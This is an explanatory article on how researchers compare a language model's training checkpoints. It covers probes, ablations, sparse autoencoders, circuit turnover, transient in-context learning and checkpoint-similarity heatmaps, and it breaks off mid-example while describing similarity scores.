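# Comparing a Model's Training Checkpoints: Methods, Heatmaps and the Inferences They Support

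## What is a training checkpoint, and what can be measured on it?

A training checkpoint, sometimes called a snapshot, is a saved copy of a machine-learning model's weights at one step of its training. Developers save checkpoints mostly so that they can restart from the last copy if a machine fails. Researchers also take the same measurement on many checkpoints of one model to see roughly when an ability or an internal structure appeared, and whether it built up slowly or in a short burst. They usually draw the results as a curve or as a heatmap, a grid whose colours stand for numbers. Most of this work now concerns language models.

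### How a language model trains

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The function's adjustable numbers are called weights, and a model can have anywhere from a few million to many billions of them. The weights start out random, so an untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each token a probability of roughly 1 in 50,000, whatever the text.

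Training consists of many repeated steps. In each step, the training program runs the model on a batch of text and computes the loss, a score for how badly the model predicted the text. For a single token the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The untrained model's probability of 1 in 50,000 gives a loss of about 10.8, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. The program then calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to lower the batch's average loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly at once. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. It normally follows a schedule, rising from near zero in a short warmup and falling again before the end, so a thousand steps late in training can move the weights much less than a thousand steps in the middle.

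The non-profit research group EleutherAI built the Pythia family of models specifically for this kind of study. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained them on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or 2,097,152 tokens per step. Every model ran for 143,000 steps and so saw about 300 billion tokens. The learning rate was 0.001 for the model with 70 million parameters (weights) and 0.00012 for the one with 12 billion.

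All of that is pretraining: predicting the next token of a huge pile of text. Some developers now divide it into stages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a second "mid-training" stage that adds new knowledge and patches weak capabilities. The product of pretraining is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Post-training turns it into an assistant, commonly in this order:

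- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers;
- preference training, often by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better of two answers relative to the worse one;
- reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

### What the file holds and what it leaves out

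The weights are enough to run a model, but resuming training as if it had never stopped also requires the optimiser state. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each update. For EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX model, the documentation copied on ecosyste.ms lists a download of 39 gigabytes without the optimiser state and 268 with it. Because the state adds so much to the file size, public checkpoints often leave it out. EleutherAI does publish it for some Pythia models, in separate collections such as *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints*, and directs anyone who only wants to run the model to the smaller files.

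The omission doesn't affect measurements of the model as it stood, but it matters to someone who wants to resume from step 50,000 with different data and see what changes. The averages must then start from zero, so the results combine the disruption caused by the restart with the effect of the data.

Weights also don't include a record of the training text. If a measure jumps between steps 20,000 and 21,000, the two files alone don't show what the model read in between. To address this, Biderman and colleagues released a script that rebuilds the exact contents of every batch, and the first *OLMo* (2024) release included similar tools.

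### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at each position and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Pythia uses an arrangement in which the two halves of a layer work side by side, and leaving out some rescaling, it looks like this:

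$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \text{Attention}(h_l) + \text{MLP}(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream on entering layer $l$. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position's vector separately. Attention moves information between positions, using several attention heads in parallel. For each token, a head computes proportions over that token and the ones before it, then copies in a blend of their information in those proportions. One head might attend mostly to the previous word, while another might link an ambiguous word to the context that determines its meaning. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looked for heads of the second kind across the training of a very small Pythia model.

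The smallest model in the original Pythia paper has 6 layers with 8 heads each and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. The largest has 36 layers, 40 heads per layer and a width of 5,120. An activation is any vector that the model computes at a given layer for a given token. Activations depend on the input text, while the weights within one checkpoint are the same for every input.

### Three kinds of measure

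The weights themselves are the simplest thing to measure, since this requires no text. A standard choice is the norm of a matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, $\|W\| = \sqrt{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}^2}$. Computing this for one attention matrix at every saved step and plotting the curve takes minutes. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024) goes further and tracks the statistical distribution of the parameters over 143 Pythia checkpoints. However, it is hard to tell from weight measures how the model's behavior has changed. A norm can double with little effect on the output if a later rescaling step cancels the change.

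Measuring activations requires running a fixed set of texts through each checkpoint. The classic tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained probes for seven properties, including part of speech, sentiment and topic. For each token $x$, they collected the activation $h_l(x)$ at every layer, combined the layers in a weighted sum $h(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l h_l(x)$, and multiplied the result by a matrix $\theta$ to get a score for each class. They learned the weights $\alpha$ and the matrix $\theta$ while keeping the language model frozen. They evaluated the probes by macro-F1, a kind of accuracy in which rare classes count as much as common ones. Macro-F1 began to improve around step 1,000, rose quickly until about step 10,000 and then levelled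 off for most properties, though less reliably in the smallest models.

Behavioural measures use only the model's outputs. The most basic is the loss on one token. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities that checkpoints give to "books." and "book." after the opening "I love", adding up the log-probabilities when a word has several tokens. The full stop is needed because "book" alone could begin a grammatical phrase such as "book clubs". By the end of pretraining, the models preferred the correct form by a factor of roughly 30 to 35 across all such tests. After post-training, a researcher may care more about how often a behaviour occurs, which can be measured by giving each checkpoint the same few hundred harmful requests and counting the refusals. That count is not very informative for a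 base model, because it hasn't been trained to refuse.

Even a simple behavioural measure can depend on numerical precision. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) computed word probabilities for Pythia with 32-bit numbers because of a known problem with the 16-bit precision that EleutherAI used in training. Two groups that load the same checkpoints at different precisions could get different curves.

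Researchers can also take measurements during training instead of from saved checkpoints. *TRACE* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) describes a toolkit that does this, every 500 steps in its sample configuration. That gives finer resolution than most public checkpoint collections, but only for measures the researchers thought of beforehand, whereas anyone with saved checkpoints can apply new measures to them years later.

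### What a probe can read and what the model uses

A high probe score is easy to over-read, in two ways.

A probe's score may come from the probe itself rather than the model. As van der Wal and colleagues point out, an ordinary probe can learn to map even random activations to the right labels. They added a penalty that favours simple probes and used the untrained model at step 0 as a baseline. Another safeguard is the control task, in which the researcher gives words arbitrary labels and trains the same sort of probe to predict them. If the probe does nearly as well on the arbitrary labels as on the real ones, its score reflects its capacity to memorise more than anything in the model.

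The other problem remains even when the probe is good. A probe shows that information is present in the activations in a form that a simple classifier can decode, but not that the model uses it. The residual stream can carry a lot of information that no later layer uses. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that work between 2016 and 2019 built up a rich catalogue of information present in activations, and they warn that care is still needed in drawing conclusions from its presence.

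To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene on the model. Ablation means removing or neutralising part of the model and seeing what gets worse. For an attention head, this can be as crude as replacing its output with zeros, or with its average output over many texts, and then measuring the loss again. A variant called amnesic probing removes information instead of a component. Suppose a probe reads from the activations whether the subject of a sentence is plural. The researcher deletes the directions that the probe relies on and checks whether the model still writes "the dogs bark" and not "the dogs barks". If agreement gets much worse, and deleting a random direction of similar size does much less harm, the model was using that information. If agreement doesn't change, either the model did not need the information for this task or it used a second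 copy elsewhere. Distinguishing between these explanations takes more ablations.

This distinction matters when comparing checkpoints because the two changes can happen at different steps. Plurality could become decodable at step 1,000 but only start to determine the verb form at step 5,000. A probe curve would show the first change and an ablation curve the second, so a claim that the model "learned agreement at step 1,000" would mistakenly rely on the probe curve.

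Probes have a further limit, which is that somebody must choose the property and supply labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither. It is a separate small network that learns to rewrite each activation $h$ as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list $f$ is much longer than $h$, often by a factor of ten or more, and the SAE is trained to keep $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while making most entries of $f$ zero. Each nonzero entry stands for a candidate feature, a property of the input that the model represents as a direction in activation space. The researcher tries to name the feature by reading the texts that activate it. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024, SAEs were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. A feature describes what the activations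 contain, so ablation is again needed to test whether the model uses it. An SAE is also specific to the checkpoint it was trained on. One way around this is to use a crosscoder, which learns one shared dictionary for several checkpoints.

### The public collections

Pythia remains the standard model suite for comparing checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues released 154 checkpoints for each model: step 0, then steps doubling from 1 to 512, then every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Anyone can load a checkpoint by name, such as "step3000". According to the model card, *Pythia-70M*, EleutherAI trained the suite twice, and three of the model sizes in the first version used batches of 4 million tokens, so step numbers from that version do not line up with the current ones.

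The early checkpoints, saved at doubling step numbers, are valuable because they capture learning that evenly spaced ones would miss. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that Pythia models start to pick up word endings by about 100 million tokens, or around step 48. Seven of the saved checkpoints fall before that point, whereas saving every 1,000 steps would leave only the untrained model. Coverage is thinner between steps 1,000 and 5,000 (roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens), where the public series has five checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues cite work that found a variety of internal circuits forming in Pythia models during that period. Many studies also use fewer checkpoints than are available. *Start Making Sense(s)* used all 154 for its smallest model and 20 for the others.

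A single run per model size can't show how much of a result is due to chance. PolyPythias adds nine runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. These 45 runs produced about 7,000 checkpoints and mostly followed very similar paths. Each run has its own random seed, which sets the initial weights and the make-up of the batches. All the runs use the same text, but the training code shuffles the documents before cutting them into sequences, so no two runs train on exactly the same sequences.

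The OLMo models cover more of the modern pipeline. The first release had over 500 checkpoints per model, at intervals of 1,000 steps. For OLMo 2, outsiders can also download the result of each post-training stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the stages for the 1-billion-parameter model as base, SFT, DPO, a first round of reinforcement learning, and the final Instruct model. *Olmo 3* (2025) extends this to what it calls the model flow, with checkpoints and data for every stage. However, Shirin Abkenar and colleagues could not date the onset of word endings in OLMo 3 because the release has no checkpoints from early enough in training.

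Before comparing models from different developers' staged releases, researchers need to check which model each one was trained from. *Coopshift* (2026) assembled a base model, an SFT model and a preference-trained or reinforcement-trained model from each of seven families. In one family, InternLM2, the published base model had received additional pretraining that the SFT model's actual parent had not. The difference between the published base model and the SFT model therefore reflects that pretraining as well as SFT.

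The newest large addition is Prelude 9B, from the European consortium OpenEuroLLM. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) dates the release to 2 December 2026. According to the consortium's announcement, *Prelude 9B*, the release includes the base model, intermediate checkpoints, code, logs and training data, with a post-trained version to follow. The model was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. According to OpenEuroLLM's checkpoint card, each step processed about 8.4 million tokens, and the learning rate warmed up over 4,000 steps, held steady, then fell linearly over the last fifth of training. The consortium saved a checkpoint every 2,400 steps.

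That is one checkpoint per 20 billion tokens, compared with one per 2.1 billion for Pythia. Prelude is a different model trained on different data, but if its early development followed roughly the same timetable as Pythia's, it had learned word endings and formed its first circuits before the first checkpoint after the start of training. The collection looks much better suited to studying the later part of training, where it includes checkpoints from before and after the final fall in the learning rate. The data for that last phase was not yet available when OpenEuroLLM made the announcement.

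### What outsiders cannot see

Collections like these are rare. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes most leading models as either closed or only partly open, with published weights but little information about training. Outsiders can apply every tool above to a model with open weights, but usually only to the finished model and perhaps its base version, because the intermediate checkpoints aren't released. If the model is closed, they can only send prompts and read answers, which limits them to behavioural measures on the versions the company sells.

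Outsiders can't see the intermediate checkpoints, data order, learning-rate schedule, or any restarts or abandoned runs for those closed models unless the company discloses them. Independent researchers therefore learn how language models develop mainly by studying models that are small by current standards. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and the largest one with repeated runs has 410 million parameters.

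## What does a single checkpoint show, and what does it hide?

Most research on the insides of language models examines one checkpoint, usually the last. One checkpoint is enough to support three kinds of claim:

- The activations contain some piece of information, in a form that a probe can read.
- A component matters for a behaviour on certain inputs, because ablating it changes the behaviour.
- The model behaves in a certain way at a certain rate on given prompts. If it refuses 180 out of 200 harmful requests, its refusal rate on requests of that kind is about 90%, with a sampling error of roughly 4 percentage points either way.

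Sparse autoencoder results, like probe results, need to be compared with results from an untrained model. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which sparse autoencoders produced plausible features even for networks with random weights.

All three claims concern the model at one step, so they do not show where a structure came from, whether it is growing or fading, whether the model needed it in order to learn, or whether it will survive further training.

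### Saphra's argument for studying development

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, argued for looking at earlier checkpoints in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). The title is her name for studying only the final state of a model and ignoring how it got there.

Her first premise is that people who notice a trait tend to invent a purpose for it, as in folk tales about how the leopard got its spots. Researchers do something similar when they find a neat pattern in a trained model, such as attention that follows a sentence's grammar, and assume the model relies on it.

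Saphra agrees that causal claims require interventions, but her second premise is that interventions on a finished model have limits. Researchers can often make only slight edits to particular units, and these edits miss the interactions between features. An edit also puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so the model may behave erratically even if the edited part played no role in its normal strategy.

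The third premise is that training can leave behind structures that no longer do what they once did, or never did anything. Saphra borrows four possibilities from evolutionary biology. A structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. It may have depended on something earlier, as a complex eye depends on simple light sensing. It may have lost out to a competing structure, or it may be a side effect with no function. Early in training, language models behave much like tables of short word sequences, and they show more linguistic patterns only later, so training has many chances to leave such structures behind.

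She concludes that researchers should repeat their analysis on several earlier checkpoints and see whether their explanation still makes sense. In an example from her own work, her co-authors had fine-tuned text classifiers with different seeds and found that the resulting models fell into distinct clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that training runs got trapped in one cluster or another, but one cluster might simply have contained slower runs that would eventually move to the other. Intermediate checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more tightly connected to it as training went on, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

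In a 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra distinguished how a model works from why it works that way. Someone might find that a certain neuron is active just before the model writes French, and that raising its activation produces more French. She thinks such findings leave out the why, which researchers need to predict what the model will do in future. She added that if a structure is responsible for a function, the two might be expected to arise together during training, so researchers can also test the link by checking whether they do.

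The second premise seems to count against a series of ablations as much as against a single one, because ablating part of an intermediate checkpoint also puts that checkpoint in an unfamiliar state. The argument depends much more on the third premise, the empirical claim that trained networks contain leftovers that look important. The best-studied example comes from image classifiers.

### Class-selective neurons

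Some neurons in an image classifier respond much more strongly to one class of image, such as cats, than to the rest. The usual measure is a selectivity index:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, $\mu_{-max}$ is its average activation on all other classes, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For example, a neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

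Several groups had already ablated selective neurons in trained networks and often found little harm. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that this can't show whether a network needs to learn selectivity in the first place. Ablation removes a neuron from a network that developed with that neuron in place, and other neurons may duplicate its job. So they suppressed selectivity during training instead, by adding a term to the loss:

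$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Cross-entropy is the ordinary classification loss, and $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the neurons outside the output layer. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity. Each setting has 20 networks trained with different seeds.

For ResNet18, an image network, on the Tiny ImageNet dataset, a selectivity penalty of $\alpha = -1$ cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At $\alpha = -3$, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with no penalty. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy increasingly. The other networks did not improve. ResNet20 on CIFAR10 lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and about 2% when it fell by a factor of 20. A third network, similar to VGG16, lost about 0.5% when selectivity fell by a factor of five. Rewarding selectivity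 hurt accuracy in all three networks.

Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the networks had kept their selectivity in combinations of neurons, where the penalty would not detect it. They searched for the most selective combinations and found that those had become less selective too.

If networks do fine without much selectivity, it is odd that they learn so much of it. To look for an explanation, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity during training in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They trained ten copies of a larger network, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet photo collection for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and measured selectivity after each epoch. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, dropped over the next few and then settled. It stayed high in the last block of layers,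 next to the output.

They then ablated neurons at different epochs, starting with the most selective. In the early and middle layers, this did more damage in the first epochs than later, though one of the three blocks showed the pattern less clearly. Removing random neurons did more damage at every epoch, so selective neurons were never the most important ones in those layers.

The suppression experiment is the most informative. Ranadive and colleagues applied a strong penalty, $\alpha = -20$, to the early and middle layers only, and varied when it began:

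- When the penalty applied from epoch 0 onward, training and validation accuracy were significantly worse throughout.
- When it began at any point from epoch 1 to epoch 5, the networks did about as well as those with no penalty.
- When it applied only for the first few epochs, the networks recovered slowly, over more than 20 further epochs.

The strength of the penalty explains much of the difference between this result and that of Leavitt and Morcos, who penalised selectivity from the start and saw accuracy rise in one network. At $\alpha = -1$, the setting that gave Leavitt and Morcos their best result, Ranadive and colleagues saw little difference between networks with and without the penalty. Saphra's remark to Quanta Magazine that performance "actually improves" when researchers prevent these neurons from forming is therefore too general, though it fits ResNet18 under mild suppression.

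The missing selectivity also may not have caused the damage. With $\alpha = -20$, an average selectivity of 0.3 would add 6 to the loss, nearly as much as the 6.9 from random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Such a large penalty might disrupt a newly initialised network in other ways. The later-starting runs show that the same penalty does little harm after one epoch, but those results don't rule out such disruption during the first epoch. Ranadive and colleagues say the mechanism is not yet understood.

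A researcher with only the last checkpoint could have ablated the selective neurons in the early layers and correctly concluded that the trained network hardly relies on them. But they could not have discovered from that checkpoint that selectivity was once much higher, or that strongly suppressing it in the first epoch damages training.

### An ability that appears and then fades

A single measurement also can't show whether an ability is improving or declining. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied it in small transformers that had to label images of handwritten characters. Each training sequence contained eight labelled images and a ninth to label. At least one of the eight always showed the same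 character as the ninth, so the model could copy the label from the context. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels in its weights instead.

Two tests separated these strategies. In one, the researchers relabelled the characters as 0 or 1 at random in every sequence, which made memorised labels useless and set chance accuracy at 50%. In the other, they left the matching character out of the context, so copying couldn't help.

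In experiments by Singh and colleagues, most of which ran for 50 million steps, accuracy on the copying test rose, peaked and then declined, while memorisation slowly increased and the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with identical settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so its results showed no decline. A checkpoint with a middling score could come from either side of the peak, and the low training loss would not show that the ability was disappearing.

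They attribute the decline to the two strategies competing for room in the residual stream. Wider models, which have more room, lost in-context learning more gradually. Width did not consistently help models trained on data that only in-context learning could solve, which suggests that it reduced the competition rather than simply improving in-context learning. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline altogether, at least for as long as they trained the models. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that in-context learning also persisted when the examples in the context matched the query.

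Singh and colleagues' results show that a model can lose an ability while its loss is still falling. They don't show that large language models will lose in-context learning. Singh and colleagues used artificial data and two seeds per experiment, and they suggest that the uneven word frequencies of real language may delay any decline.

### The same behaviour from different parts

In other cases the behaviour lasts but the parts of the model that produce it change. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed several tasks through the training of Pythia models. One was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At each checkpoint they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. To test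 a set, they replaced the activations on every other connection with ones from a misleading sentence.

In the finished 160-million-parameter model, the circuit works in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others pass on that information so that the model avoids the repeated name. Finally, "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated one.

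The heads doing these jobs changed during training. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. In another task, picking a later year, the main head for finding the next item in a sequence lost that role near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 took on more of it. Task performance stayed roughly level throughout.

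Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed too by measuring how much each step depended on the expected type of head. They ablated those heads and divided the effect by the effect of ablating everything that could have fed into the step. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer, and they stayed stable once the circuit had formed. This is decent evidence that the algorithm persisted, though other components may also have contributed. They ran this check on only one task and warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of solutions.

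The claim "this model finds the name by excluding the repeated one" is therefore safer to extend from one checkpoint to others than "head 6 in layer 4 copies the name". The claim about head 6 could be true at 20 billion tokens and false at 40 billion.

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, found even more turnover in OLMo-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They ran prompts about 160 facts, such as capital cities and film directors, through 40 checkpoints and the final model, and traced which heads and MLPs contributed to each token. They sorted the heads by role. "General" heads contributed across whole sentences, while "answer-specific" heads contributed only to the answers for particular facts. Two other groups handled entities and types of relation, and the rest were inactive.

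The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423. From one checkpoint to the next, a general head had a 95% chance of staying general, while an answer-specific head had a 48% chance of keeping its role and a 29% chance of becoming inactive. The model reached 80% accuracy on facts about places by about 104 billion tokens, so much of this turnover happened after it could answer those questions well.

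Some of the turnover may reflect only small changes in what the heads did. Hakimi and colleagues counted a head as having a role if its score passed 0.1, so a head near that threshold could change category while doing much the same thing. They report that other reasonable thresholds gave the same overall trends. They also found that the answer-specific heads in the last intermediate checkpoint overlapped by only 0.2 with those in the final model, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. But that checkpoint was taken 838 billion tokens into a run of about 2.7 trillion, so more than two thirds of training was still to come.

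The MLPs looked far steadier, and most kept a general role. Hakimi and colleagues caution that this may be a result of their method. They treated each layer's MLP as one unit, although it contains many neurons, and a unit that large is likely to contribute to nearly everything. They also used a much higher threshold for MLPs, 0.9.

A head can also move from one mechanism to a related one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. A function-vector head produces a compact summary of the task in the prompt, such as "give the opposite". Researchers can insert this summary into another prompt to make the model perform the same task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and that the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt speculate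 that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one.

The finished models contain some evidence of this history. Function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads, even though few or none were among the top 2%. With only one checkpoint, this would be an unexplained correlation.

### When the final checkpoint is enough

A good reply to Saphra is that two models with identical weights respond identically to the same input, whatever their histories. Everything that determines what a deployed model does now is therefore in its weights. Saphra concedes part of this in The Gradient, writing that researchers can show that a neuron responds to some property, or that information remains accessible, without watching training. Barez and colleagues likewise write that the model that matters is the one deployed at the end of training.

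Even the class-selective neurons partly support the reply. Researchers had ablated these neurons in trained networks and found that the networks could do without many of them before Ranadive and colleagues studied how they arose. The training history explained why the neurons were there, but researchers didn't need it to find that many had become dispensable.

A model's training history can also mislead researchers. Earlier researchers had credited induction heads with in-context learning, partly because the two appeared at about the same time in training. Yin and Steinhardt tested this on 12 fully trained models. Removing function-vector heads badly hurt the models' ability to learn a task from ten examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads did about as little harm as removing random heads.

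The disagreement was partly about definitions. The earlier work had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads mattered more for that measure in most of the larger models. But for learning from examples, ablations at the final checkpoint corrected an explanation based partly on timing. This is a problem for Saphra's suggestion that a structure and its function should arise together, because a related structure may arise at the same time.

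The reply is weaker when researchers have only a partial account of the weights, which is nearly always the case. Several explanations may then fit the final model equally well, and earlier checkpoints can help rule some out. The reply also doesn't address how to train the next model. Biderman and colleagues (2026) accept that developers often need quick fixes to a finished model, but argue that such fixes give little guidance on how to prevent the problem from recurring.

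Tigges and colleagues note that many deployed models undergo further training or fine-tuning after the final pretraining checkpoint. Their results suggest that an account of the model's algorithm may well remain accurate after these changes, but they studied only pretraining. A safety monitor that reads one attention head is more likely to fail, since that head could change its role while the model's answers stay the same. Its developers would need to test the monitor again after each update, even if the model's behaviour had not visibly changed.

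## How do heatmaps compare many checkpoints at once, and how are they misread?

Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints, which form 11,781 pairs. Comparing every pair gives too many numbers to take in from a table, so researchers show them as colours in a grid. The two main kinds of grid look similar but mean different things.

### The two kinds of grid

In a measure-by-step grid, each column is a checkpoint and each row is one part of the model or one behaviour, such as a layer, an attention head, a feature or a type of question. The researcher chooses a measure, such as a probe score, computes it for each row at each checkpoint, and colours each cell by its value. Reading across a row shows how one part or behaviour changed during training, and reading down a column compares them all at one checkpoint. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues,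 2025) includes a grid like this for 50 randomly chosen features of a Pythia model, coloured by decoder norm, a proxy for how strongly a feature is present at each checkpoint.

In a similarity heatmap, the rows and columns are both checkpoints. To fill one cell, the researcher runs the same texts through two checkpoints, collects the activations at one layer of each, and computes a single score for how similar the two sets are. The cells on the diagonal compare a checkpoint with itself, so their score is 1. The half below the diagonal mirrors the half above.

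Here are two made-up examples, each with four equally spaced checkpoints:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.9 & 1 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.8 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 & 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Grid A has two bright blocks along the diagonal with a sharp boundary between them. The checkpoints inside a bright block are all alike, so the model changed little over that stretch. The boundary means that the model changed a lot between the second and third checkpoints and did not change back. It doesn't show how fast the model changed between those two saved steps.

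In grid B the colour fades slowly with distance from the diagonal. Each checkpoint differs a little from the next, and these differences add up without any abrupt change. A bright patch far from the diagonal means the model has returned to something like an earlier state. One dark row with a matching dark column means a single checkpoint resembles none of the others, and the first thing to check is whether its file is damaged.

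### A real case: accuracy and similarity side by side

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used similarity heatmaps to decide which checkpoints to study closely. They compared checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. They tested each checkpoint on subject–verb agreement, using pairs of sentences that differ only in the grammatical point being tested, and recorded the activations at the middle layer. Their figure shows accuracy above the similarity heatmap, with the same axis of training tokens.

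For Pythia, both halves of the figure show a change during the same part of training. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens (roughly steps 60 to 2,000 of 143,000), accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to above 90%, and the activations stopped resembling those of the earliest, nearly random checkpoints.

OLMo's results are harder to read. Accuracy and similarity shifted at 2 billion tokens and again at 4 billion, then settled near 33 billion. Accuracy then stayed mostly level, but the activations kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion tokens. BLOOM's accuracy levelled off after 55 billion tokens, while its activations kept changing more subtly.

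The activations for a sentence encode much more than the number of its subject, and OLMo was still learning the rest during the last 99% of its training, so the changes in similarity over that period don't show that it was reworking how it handles grammar. Accuracy also can't rise much once it is near its ceiling, even if the model becomes more confident. Depending on its formula, the similarity score may have responded to changes that make no difference to what the activations represent.

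### Three similarity scores

Bayazit and colleagues used cosine similarity. If one input produces the activation $x$ at one checkpoint and $y$ at another, the score is

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

and the researcher averages it over all the inputs. It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. The formula matches the first number in $x$ with the first in $y$, the second with the second, and so on. That is reasonable within one training run, where each checkpoint grows out of the last. Between two runs with different seeds it means very little, because nothing makes the 17th number play the same role in both.

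The other two scores avoid this problem by comparing whole sets of activations. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, proposed singular vector canonical correlation analysis, which has three steps:

1. For each checkpoint, keep only the directions that account for most of the variation in the activations, usually 99% of the variance.
2. Find a weighted mixture of one checkpoint's directions and a weighted mixture of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Then find the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. This gives correlations $\rho_1, \rho_2, \dots$
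3. Average them: $\bar{\rho} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i$, where $m$ is the smaller of the two numbers of directions.

Because the mixtures can have any weights, the score ignores rotations and also ignores stretching, as long as step 1 keeps the same directions.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, objected to scores that are unaffected by every invertible linear transformation. They proved that such a score gives the same result for all representations at least as wide as the number of inputs. The widest Pythia model has activations of 5,120 numbers, so even 5,000 sentences with one activation each would be too few for such a score to distinguish representations. The first step of SVCCA helps by reducing the width, but Kornblith and colleagues preferred a different score, centred kernel alignment (CKA).

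To compute the usual linear version of CKA, stack the activations from one checkpoint into a matrix $X$ with one row per input, do the same for the other checkpoint to get $Y$, and subtract the average from each column. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the same norm that researchers compute for weight matrices. The formula is easier to understand in another form. For each checkpoint, make a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs, which shows which inputs the model treats as similar. CKA is then the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) puts it. The score ignores rotation and overall scale but does respond to uneven stretching.

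### One change, three scores

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, and the activations for four inputs are at the corners of a square: (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). By the next checkpoint, every activation has rotated by 90 degrees, so each one has moved to the next corner.

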